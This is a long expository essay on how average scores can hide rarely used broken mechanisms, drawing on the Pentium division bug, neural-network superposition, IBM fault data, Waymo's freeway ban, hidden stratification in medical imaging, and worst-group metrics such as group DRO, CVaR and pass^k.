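# How average scores hide broken mechanisms that are rarely used

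## How a system can score well while some of its parts are broken

An average-case metric is a score, such as accuracy or mean loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions), averaged over inputs from some distribution. Engineers and researchers use these metrics to grade systems ranging from language models to arithmetic chips. Many of these systems consist of a large number of mechanisms, where a mechanism is a part of the system that does one job and is used on only some inputs. A mechanism that very few inputs need can fail every time and barely change the average. People in machine learning, interpretability and reliability engineering disagree about how much this matters and what, if anything, should replace the average.

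The best-documented example involves no learning at all. It is a fault in the division circuit of a 1993 computer chip.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers by a method called SRT division, which produces the quotient in base 4, two bits per step. School long division needs exactly the right digit each time. SRT allows the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a negative digit can later make good a digit that was slightly too large. Write *p* for the running remainder, *d* for the divisor and *q* for the digit. Each step computes

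$$p_{k+1} = 4\,(p_k - q_k d)$$

and the method works as long as the remainder stays between −8/3 and +8/3 times the divisor.

The chip looks up each quotient digit in a table of 2,048 entries, addressed by seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Using 0 in place of 2 makes the next remainder about four times its limit. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, points out that SRT can't correct such a mistake later, contrary to popular belief. The spare digits allow a choice between two valid digits in some places, but after an invalid digit the chip can't recover the correct quotient.

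The five bad entries, out of 2,048, are used far less often than their number suggests, because divisions do not use all entries equally. Edelman proved that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it. On the way to a failure, it can reach that lower entry only from the very top of the −2 or −1 region, with the chip's internal rounding at its extreme. The divisor must therefore start with one of five bit patterns and continue with six ones in a row. Only about one random divisor in 200 meets that condition, and even then most numerators cause no error. The fault also cannot occur before the ninth step, so the leading digits are correct. Overall, about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, and for operands between 1 and 2 the error never exceeds 0.00005.

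Intel's own testers found the fault in mid-1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, found that three different Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, and he made the error public. By then Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million faulty chips, according to Gwennap's December 1994 assessment, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* Intel eventually offered to replace all of them, at a cost of 475 million dollars.

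How often would an ordinary user meet the bug? Intel gave its answer in a 31-page white paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994): once in 27,000 years. That assumes that every bit pattern is equally likely and that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day. (Nine billion divisions at that rate take 9 million days, which is nearer 24,600 years, but 27,000 is the number everyone repeated.)

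IBM Research (1994) disputed both assumptions. The numbers people use in practice are not random bit patterns. For example, a computer does not get exactly 3 for 4.1 − 1.1, and the binary form of its result contains the long row of ones that makes a divisor dangerous. When IBM's researchers did simple arithmetic with prices and short decimals, between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250 of the results were dangerous divisors. They took 1 in 1,000 as typical and assumed that 1 in 100,000 numerators would then trigger the fault, which gives one error per 100 million divisions. They also assumed that a user spends 15 minutes a day on continuous recalculation, or 4.2 million divisions. On those figures, the user would get an error every 24 days.

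The two estimates differ by a factor of about 375,000. Only a factor of 90 comes from the kind of numbers being divided, and the remaining 4,200 comes from how many divisions a person does in a day. IBM's case is weak on the number of daily divisions. As Gwennap objected, recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and a repeatable fault that did not appear the first time will not appear the second. IBM also sold a competing processor. But the same assessment found that an engineer running 100 million divisions a day could expect a wrong result about every three months. Even on Intel's assumptions, 4 to 5 million chips doing 1,000 divisions a day each would together produce a wrong quotient about every two days.

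Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, shows how much the error rate depends on the inputs. Pratt started from 1, added, subtracted, multiplied and divided at random, and fed the results back in. Of 50 million divisions, 12 were faulty, or about one in 4 million. Pratt then took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided one by another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least a millionth of its value. The same five entries therefore caused error rates from one in 9 billion to one in 400, depending on the inputs. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs a system meets in use its operational profile. Nobody had measured the Pentium's, and both companies were guessing at it.

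Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff put the chip under a microscope and read the table off its transistors. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that 16 entries were missing, not five. The other 11 are harmless because, by luck, no division ever reaches them. Intel had blamed a script that dropped a few entries while copying the table. Shirriff thinks this is unlikely because the gaps follow a boundary that somebody had mistakenly shifted by 1/8. If he is right, the missing entries were a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for the same reason.

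The Pentium had a built-in test for this table, in which a small circuit ran through the addresses and compared a checksum of the contents with the expected value. The test couldn't catch the bug because the table held exactly the values its designers intended, and some of those values were wrong. Pratt adds that a tester who believes an entry is unreachable will never write a test for it. Intel fixed the bug by filling every unused entry with 2, which also made the circuit about a third smaller. The affair helped push chip makers towards formal verification, which checks designs by mathematical proof. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel about the size of the danger, since Nicely seems to be the only person who ever noticed the bug in real use.

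### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose that each input needs exactly one mechanism. Call the share of inputs that need mechanism *i* its activation frequency, *p*, and call its error rate on just those inputs its conditional error, *e*. Then

$$\text{average error} = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

For the Pentium's bad entries taken together, *e* is 1 and *p* is about one in 9 billion. A tester who sees only the sum cannot distinguish this chip from one in which every division has a one-in-9-billion chance of going wrong.

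The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. Suppose a system has 10,000 mechanisms whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most common is used half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The sum of 1/rank from 1 to 10,000 is about 9.79, so the most common mechanism handles 10.2 percent of inputs and the rarest handles about one in 98,000. The terms for the rarest 1,000 add up to about 0.105. If those mechanisms, a tenth of the total, all fail completely, accuracy drops by 0.105/9.79, or about 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if only the most common mechanism failed, on about a tenth of its inputs.

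A random test of 10,000 inputs would produce about 108 of these failures. They would come from only about 100 of the broken mechanisms, and the test would never use the other 900.

Frequencies of this shape are not an arbitrary choice. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use the same sum to explain why the mean loss of neural networks falls so smoothly as they grow. They suppose that a network's abilities come in discrete units, which the network either has or lacks, that the frequencies of use follow a power law, and that training picks up the common units first. If loss is *a* on inputs whose unit the network has learned and *b* on the rest, then after *n* units the mean is

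$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,p_k$$

and with frequencies proportional to 1/rank raised to the power 1 + α, the gap between this and the best possible loss shrinks as *n* to the power −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an even barer version, in which the loss is simply the summed frequencies of the skills not yet learned. On this theory a network of finite size always lacks the rare end of the list. Dead mechanisms there would be the normal condition of a trained network, with no accident like Intel's required.

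To check that this explanation can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with exponent 1.4. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Mean loss fell smoothly, but the loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. With the steeper exponent of 1.4, disabling the rarest 1,000 of 10,000 mechanisms would lower the score by less than a tenth of a point. For real language models, they measured an α of about 0.083, which would put the exponent at 1.083, close to the 1/rank of the example.

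The theory fits real models only loosely, though. When Michaud and colleagues tracked individual word predictions across the Pythia family of models, most predictions improved at several model sizes rather than at one, which suggests that a typical prediction draws on several units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. A sudden improvement on a task also does not show that the model has learned a single unit, since, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes, learning several units partially can look the same.

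If an input needs several mechanisms and fails when any one of them fails, the sum in the formula is an upper limit on the average error, not its exact value. The average error may be far lower than the sum when one mechanism can substitute for another.

### Why neural networks might resemble the Pentium

The evidence for a resemblance comes from activations, the numbers that a neural network's internal units produce for a given input. Nobody can find the network's table of mechanisms by examining its transistors.

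A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. A language model might have one direction for grammatical gender and another for some famous person. Most features are absent from most inputs, which is called sparse activation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature disturbs the reading of any other feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

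Superposition is useful only because rare features are seldom active together. This is also the reason to worry about it, because a bad collision between two rare features adds so little to the average loss that training does almost nothing to remove it.

Researchers have several tools for splitting a network into components, which are identifiable units (a neuron, a feature, a piece of the weights) that they take to carry a mechanism. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, so as to separate features that overlap in the activations. A circuit is a subset of components that someone claims carries out one task. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means switching components off or replacing their values to see whether the output changes.

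Language models do look sparse by these methods. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons were kept on each token (a word or piece of a word) in one large model, its loss rose by 2.9 percent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

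Other models depend on far more than five entries in a table. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold.

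Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled image network, and that researchers can understand most neurons directly. That would make components easier to find, but rarely used ones could still be broken. The 2.9 percent is also an average, so it could hide the loss of a rare ability that the ablation wiped out. Tigges and colleagues describe one neuron that is used mainly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes. A test on ordinary text could pass this neuron because it works for Colorado, even if its tornado use were broken. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the related worry that such findings depend on which prompts the researchers chose.

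### Three things that an average can hide

It's easy to run together a rare input, a rare output and a broken mechanism. They call for different tests.

A faulty Pentium gives the wrong answer every time it divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Such inputs are rare, and finding one may take billions of tries, but once someone has found it, anybody can repeat the error. One Pentium engineer thought this repeatability was why the public outcry grew so loud.

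Some early Intel 386 chips had a different fault. They usually multiplied ordinary numbers correctly, but at certain temperatures and voltages they unpredictably gave wrong answers. A language model that picks its words partly at random can also fail unpredictably, answering a common question well 9,999 times and dangerously once. Adding more questions to the test does little to catch this kind of fault, so the tester has to ask the same question many times.

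A broken mechanism can cause either kind of failure. In the Pentium it was the missing entries, and in the 386 it was a circuit layout with too little electrical margin. An inspector can sometimes find the fault without seeing a wrong answer, as Shirriff could have done from the Pentium's transistors alone. Inspection also finds faults that will never matter, like the 11 missing Pentium entries that no division reaches. A failure on a rare input does not prove that any one part is broken, because two features that each work correctly may have interfered with each other.

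An error rate counts every failure the same, however bad it is. According to Gwennap, a wrong quotient might spoil one pixel in a game or lead to an incorrectly designed machine part. The second outcome belongs to the tail, the rare and extreme end of a distribution of errors or harms.

There are five main views on how to judge such a system. The first is that average performance on the inputs it will meet in use is the right measure, because a part that almost nobody needs can do little harm. The second, held by critics of the average, is that the system should be scored on its worst subgroups of inputs and its worst results over repeated runs. The third is that testers should estimate the probability of rare failures, including those too rare to show up in any practical test. The fourth, which is closest to interpretability research, is that testers should identify the components and test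 each one on inputs that need it, however uncommon those are. The fifth and most demanding is that only a proof covering every permitted input is enough.

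## The case for judging a system by its average performance

Defenders of the average begin with what a system's mistakes cost its users. Users give it some mix of inputs, it gets some of them wrong, and each mistake costs something. Let *c* be the cost of a failure in mechanism *i*. Adding it to the sum for the average error gives the expected loss per use:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i\, e_i\, c_i$$

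A mechanism can hurt users only through its own term in this sum. If users never need it, it can be completely broken without hurting them, and an engineer who repairs it takes time away from something they do need. On this view, it also doesn't matter whether a given number of failures all come from one broken part or are spread across all inputs, as long as each failure does the same harm.

Over enough uses, a system's average loss per use gets close to its expected loss. The system with the lower expected loss will therefore almost certainly cause smaller total losses, whatever state its parts are in. Repairs are also risky, because changing one part can break another.

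### Testing in proportion to use

The sum is useless without the frequencies, and software engineers have a method for getting them. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* explains that in the engineer John Musa's approach to testing, the operational profile is a complete set of operations with their probabilities of occurrence. An operation is a major task that the system finishes before handing back control. For example, slides by Musa (1999) give a profile for Fone Follower, a product that forwards telephone calls, in which 18 percent of use is answered voice calls with no pager involved, 17 percent is unanswered ones and 15 percent is faxes.

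Testers then draw their test cases in the same proportions. Out of 1,000 tests, about 150 would cover faxing, and an operation that makes up one use in 10,000 would most likely not be tested. Musa's applications of a profile also include reducing the number of little-used operations, which deals with rarely used parts by removing them.

Harlan Mills of IBM and two colleagues developed the Cleanroom method, which *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger) presents as statistical quality control for software. Programmers must argue on paper that their code meets its specification, and they may not compile or run it. A separate team does all the testing. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) recommends that this team model the software's use as a Markov process, which is a list of the states a user can be in, with the probability of moving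 from each state to each of the others. The team draws random tests from the model and records how long the software runs between failures. After each round of fixes, it estimates the factor by which the changes multiplied the mean time to failure. A factor below 1 means the changes made the software worse.

Their main example is the IBM Wheelwriter, an electronic typewriter with 63,000 lines of code, which IBM developed using some of these ideas. After six years and millions of users, nobody had reported a software failure. But a typewriter has a narrow range of uses, and users may well mistake a software failure for their own typing error.

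In the rival method, coverage testing, testers try to run every path through the program. Cobb and Mills object that it is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. Their evidence that this is a flaw comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM's fault records.

### What Adams found in IBM's fault records

Adams examined the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. The products included an operating system, a database system and a COBOL compiler. He also knew how much customers had used them, which is rare. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM had the figures because it charged by machine usage. Adams treated failures as random events and gave each fault its own rate. Averaged over the nine products, his results in Cobb and Mills's version look like this:

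| Years of use per failure from one such fault | Share of faults (%) | Share of failures that users meet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,580 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| 158 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 1.58 | 0.4 | 30.0 |

The years are total years of use across many machines, which is how a fault that appears once in 5,000 years could be observed. The rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The two rarest classes hold 61.6 percent of the faults but cause 2.9 percent of the failures, while the two most frequent hold 1.4 percent of the faults and cause 53.7 percent of the failures. The nine products were also surprisingly similar, with 5,000-year faults making up between 31 and 35 percent of the faults in each.

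Cobb and Mills calculate that the next fix from usage testing improves reliability 21 times as much as the next fix from coverage testing, but their table supports a ratio of about 30. A fault picked at random from the table causes an average of 0.0084 failures per year of use, while a fault found in proportion to how often it causes failures averages 0.25. Both ratios hold only for the early fixes. The four most frequent classes contain 9 percent of the faults but cause 85 percent of the failures. Once testers have removed them, only rare faults remain, and usage testing finds those slowly.

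Adams asked whether IBM's customers should install fixes for faults that other customers had met, or wait until a fault caused them trouble. He concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from fixing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life. For most faults that surface after the code has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer is better off waiting.

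One reason to wait is that fixes can create new faults. Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, cites earlier work by Adams showing that this happens at least 15 percent of the time. (Cobb and Mills say that earlier fixes caused most of the failures Adams traced, which is hard to reconcile with 15 percent, so the lower figure is the safer one to use.) If new faults resemble old ones, each fix adds an average of 0.15 × 0.0084, or about 0.0013, failures per year of use, while removing a 5,000-year fault prevents only 0.0002. The fix would cause about six times as many failures as it prevented. A fix breaks even when the fault it removes would cause a failure about once in 790 years, so fixing any fault in the first two rows of the table, which contain most of the known faults, would make the software less reliable.

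This overstates the lasting harm, because people would quickly notice the worst of the new faults and fix them too. But anyone who wants to repair every broken mechanism in a large system still has to answer the argument. A modern team with better tests might break something far less often than 15 percent of the time, which would move the break-even point towards rarer faults.

Adams's table has a limit of another kind. It counts failures and ignores what each one cost.

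### Weighting failures by cost

Imagine a program that calculates drug doses in a hospital. On one use in 100 it shows a badly rounded number, and a nurse spends a dollar's worth of time entering it again. On one use in a million it gives a tenfold overdose, at a cost of 5 million dollars in harm. The expected loss per use is

$$\frac{1}{100}\times \$1 \;+\; \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times \$5{,}000{,}000 \;=\; \$0.01 + \$5.00$$

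The overdose, a one-in-a-million failure, accounts for 99.8 percent of the loss. Fixing the rounding would raise the program's accuracy from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent and save one cent per use, while fixing the overdose would save five dollars per use but leave accuracy at 99 percent, to the nearest thousandth of a point.

A careful defender of the average weights each mistake by its severity. Accuracy is the special case in which all mistakes count equally, and much of the criticism of average scores is really criticism of that assumption. Mills recognized that some failures matter more than others. In his version of Cleanroom, testers divide the possible uses into strata by how critical they are as well as how common, and an important case can be its own stratum, so that the team is certain to test it. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial on Musa's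 method, likewise teaches testers to consider criticality along with the profile when they allocate test cases.

The sum is easier to write down than to measure. If the hospital tries its program on 10,000 randomly chosen uses, there is a 99 percent chance that no overdose appears, and the estimated loss is then about one cent. If a single overdose appears, the estimate is about $500. The true figure is $5.01, and almost no test of this size would give an estimate close to it. Putting the overdose in its own stratum helps, but only if somebody has already thought of that failure. Advocates of testing and advocates of proof both face the problem of how many failure-free trials it takes to support a claim about a rare failure.

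### Scale, changing use and unknown costs

A common objection is that even rare failures happen often when a system has enough users, as the calculations for the Pentium showed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, so a failure that happens once every million miles would happen about four times a week.

Defenders of averages reply that the benefits grow at the same rate. At that mileage, Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. A system that is better than the alternative for one user is still better for a million users, so the headline number of failures is not a basis for choosing between systems.

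The number of machines in use doesn't affect how systems compare, but it changes which repairs are worth paying for. Suppose a fault occurs once in 5,000 years of use and costs 1,000 dollars each time. It costs the owner of one machine 20 cents a year, so no sensible owner would pay an engineer to remove it. Across a million machines it costs 200,000 dollars a year, and the manufacturer only has to write the fix once. The repair is therefore worth making when expected loss is added up over all users. A fix that causes more failures than it prevents is not worth making at any scale, because the new failures also multiply with the number of machines.

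The usage profile is a weaker part of the argument, because people change how they use a system. In a simulation of programs containing coding mistakes, published on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, changing only the distribution of the inputs could raise the failure rate to 3.9 times its level under uniform inputs. With other mistakes, the same change might have lowered the rate. The rate changed far more in Pratt's experiments on the Pentium. Once a fault is public, an attacker can choose inputs that trigger it, so its frequency in ordinary use no longer matters.

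A defender of the average can answer that testers who have kept a separate error rate for each operation can recalculate the average for a new usage profile. But testing in proportion to use gives the least information about rarely used operations, which are the ones a shift in use could make important. Suppose an operation has 0.1 percent of the use and fails half the time. It adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a test of 1,000 uses would include it about once. If its share rises to 10 percent, it adds 5 points, and the testers' only estimate of its error rate comes from that one trial. Even if overall use doesn't shift, hardly any user has the average profile, which is why some prefer to score subgroups.

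Nobody can put a dollar figure on a death, a leaked secret or a lost reputation to within a factor of ten, and nearly all of the expected loss in the hospital example came from one such figure. I think the defence is still mostly right here, because anyone who decides whether to release a system has put some value on its worst failures, if only by implication, and writing the value down lets other people argue with it. A rough figure is often enough, but only when the probability of the failure is known. The overdose, for example, outweighs the rounding error if it costs more than 10,000 dollars, and no one would dispute that it does. If both the probability and the cost of a failure could be wrong by a factor of 100, their product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000, which makes the expected loss little more than a guess.

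### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with the company's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, the difference amounts to 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95 percent.

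Evidence for the advantage also comes from outside the company. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

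On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but the department called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety." The order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere.

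In *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Parks counts 13 earlier incidents in closed freeway work zones, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco, which led Waymo to suspend freeway rides in May. It then recalled all 3,871 cars that used the software. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes. The car sometimes put avoiding another hazard first and sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. The second sounds like a broken mechanism, but the first could happen with every mechanism working as intended if the software ranked them wrongly. Other Waymo recalls concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, and chains and gates, all of which a taxi meets on a small share of its miles.

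Waymo's average never measured freeway driving, so it did not hide this fault. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, because the cars had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. A defender of the average could also cite the regulator's decision. The department treated freeways as a separate operation with its own risks and did not restrict service on surface streets, where Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week. A car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people, so a few harmless incidents may still imply a large expected loss.

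The ban may also cause harm if some of the passengers now make the same trips with human drivers. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Whether that finding applies here depends on how often the cars crash on freeways compared with human drivers, and Waymo has not published that comparison. The incident counts don't give the conditional error either, because they don't include how many closures the cars passed. Thirteen failures would be a much higher rate over 50 closures than over 50,000.

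Weighting crashes by the harm they cause widens the gap, because deaths get the most weight and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. It groups them with serious injuries instead.

The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about today's cars. Waymo replies, reasonably, that safety researchers often pool versions, that dividing the miles would leave too few for each version, and that it assesses every release separately before deployment. Mills was stricter. Under his rules, any failure cancels the certification, and testing after a fix starts again without counting earlier results. Waymo's changes after the May suspension did not keep its cars out of construction zones, so under Mills's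 rules none of the miles driven before the next fix would count towards certifying the software that follows it.

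## The case for scoring the worst subgroups and repeated runs

Reimer objected that Waymo's record combined several versions of the software in one figure. Critics of average scores object to combining easy inputs with hard ones, and to combining a system's successful and failed runs at the same task. They want testers to break a score down in both ways before anyone relies on it.

### Chest X-rays and hidden stratification

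In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a neural network that looks for collapsed lungs and 13 other conditions on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and scored the two groups separately.

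They measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random scan with the condition than to a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected those cases.

The network had apparently learned to recognise the drain used to treat a collapsed lung, as well as the collapsed lung itself. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification: one label covers several distinct groups, nobody has recorded which case belongs to which group, and the system does badly on some of the groups.

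The average score would have been more representative if the test set had contained the right mix of patients. If doctors want the network for undiagnosed patients, almost none of those with collapsed lungs will have a drain, and a test set with the same mix would have given an AUC close to 0.77. But nobody could have corrected the mix without first noticing that drains mattered.

The same team found smaller gaps in a network that detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1 percent of fractures overall, but only 91.1 percent of those across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0 percent of those that a radiologist classed as subtle. Some gaps matter little, such as one in a network tested on a set of bone and joint X-rays. Its AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which is rarely urgent. The original labels had also missed 40 percent of the degenerative cases, which may explain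 some of the gap.

### Two scores for the worst cases

The simplest alternative to the average is worst-group error, the highest error rate of any subgroup. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst share α of cases, where the tester chooses α. To calculate it for subgroups, the tester sorts them from highest error rate to lowest, takes inputs from the top of the list until they make up a share α of the total, and averages the subgroup error rates over those inputs.

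Take an invented program that reads addresses on envelopes:

| Kind of address | Share of envelopes (%) | Error rate (%) | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Neat handwriting | 25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Untidy handwriting | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Water-damaged | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Non-Latin script | 1 | 60 | 0.6 |

The average error is 2.5 percent and the worst-group error is 60 percent. For CVaR at 5 percent, the worst 5 percent of envelopes are all those in non-Latin scripts and all the water-damaged ones:

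$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{1 \times 60\% + 4 \times 10\%}{5} = 20\%$$

At 10 percent, CVaR also includes half of the untidy handwriting and falls to 12 percent. At 1 percent it equals the worst-group error, and at 100 percent it equals the average.

Worst-group error depends heavily on how the tester draws the groups. If the post office merges the last two rows into "difficult envelopes", the worst-group error drops from 60 to 20 percent, although the program hasn't changed. CVaR at 5 percent stays at 20 percent in this case, but it needs groups too. If a tester applies it to single envelopes, each either right or wrong, the errors fill half of the worst 5 percent. The result is then 50 percent, which is just the average error divided by 0.05.

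CVaR can also hide a rare mechanism almost as completely as the average does. A mechanism that serves one input in 100,000 and fails every time adds at most 0.02 percentage points to CVaR at 5 percent. Worst-group error would show the failure in full, but only if someone had put those inputs in their own group.

### Training for the worst group

A developer who already knows the groups can train a network to do well on the worst of them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the group that is currently doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient way to do this:

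1. Label every training example with its group, and give each group a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw an example from some group and calculate the network's loss ℓ on it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
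5. Repeat with a new example.

Groups with high losses gain weight, and the network learns more from them until some other group becomes the worst.

Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst group using photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training got 97.3 percent of new pictures right on average but only 60.0 percent in its worst group.

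Group DRO alone raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.9 percent. On a second task, identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 percent, the same as with ordinary training. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves almost no training loss in any group for group DRO to use in setting the group weights. The failures then appear only on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on the size of the network's own weights, which stops it from memorising the training examples. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6 percent on the worst group of birds and 86.7 percent on the worst group of faces. A further adjustment for small groups, which overfit more, raised the figure for birds to 90.5 percent.

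Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy on the birds from 97.3 to 93.7 percent, so the network makes more than twice as many mistakes overall. If every mistake matters equally and the mix of pictures stays as it was in training, a defender of the average should prefer the original network. Group DRO makes sense when mistakes in the rare group matter more, or when that group may become common.

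Simpler methods sometimes do nearly as well as group DRO. In a separate comparison with more tuning, Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples from each group equally often. Accuracy on the worst group of birds was 88.0 percent, against 91.4 percent for group DRO. But on a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the method's worst-group accuracy was 64.8 percent, below both ordinary training (66.4) and group DRO (77.7).

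*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that methods like group DRO assume somebody already knows the groups or can approximate them. Later variants need fewer group labels, for example by concentrating on the examples that are hardest for the model. But in hospitals, the records developers have often don't distinguish the patients on whom the model fails from the rest.

### Finding groups that nobody has named

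Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list every subtype in advance and label the test data with them, which is how the team found the weakness on subtle hip fractures. This takes a lot of work and misses any subtype the experts didn't think of. A reviewer can instead look through the system's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. This is quicker, but the reviewer can easily overlook a dangerous pattern that occurs only a few times.

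The third way is to search for subgroups with an algorithm. The team used k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping nearby points, on the network's internal activations for each test scan, then compared the clusters' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs: 84 percent of the scans in the low-error cluster had a drain, against 17 percent in the high-error cluster. It found almost nothing on the bone and joint X-rays. Scans showing metal hardware, which the network classified well, made up 26 percent of one cluster and 29 percent of the other.

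*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a technician took the image. If one of those differences causes the errors, the network's activations may contain little trace of it, in which case clustering them won't reveal it. It may also be missing from hospital records.

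### Repeating the same task

Some systems get the same input right on one run and wrong on the next, so testers run each task several times. They can then report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. This suits work such as programming, where a developer can test several attempts and discard the bad ones. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a model handles simulated customer service requests, introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. This suits customer service better, because a customer whose booking the model cancels by mistake doesn't benefit from its successful runs.

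Suppose that a model has a 97 percent chance of success on every task and that its runs are independent. Then

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - 0.03^4 \approx 99.9999\% \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^4 = 0.97^4 \approx 88.5\%$$

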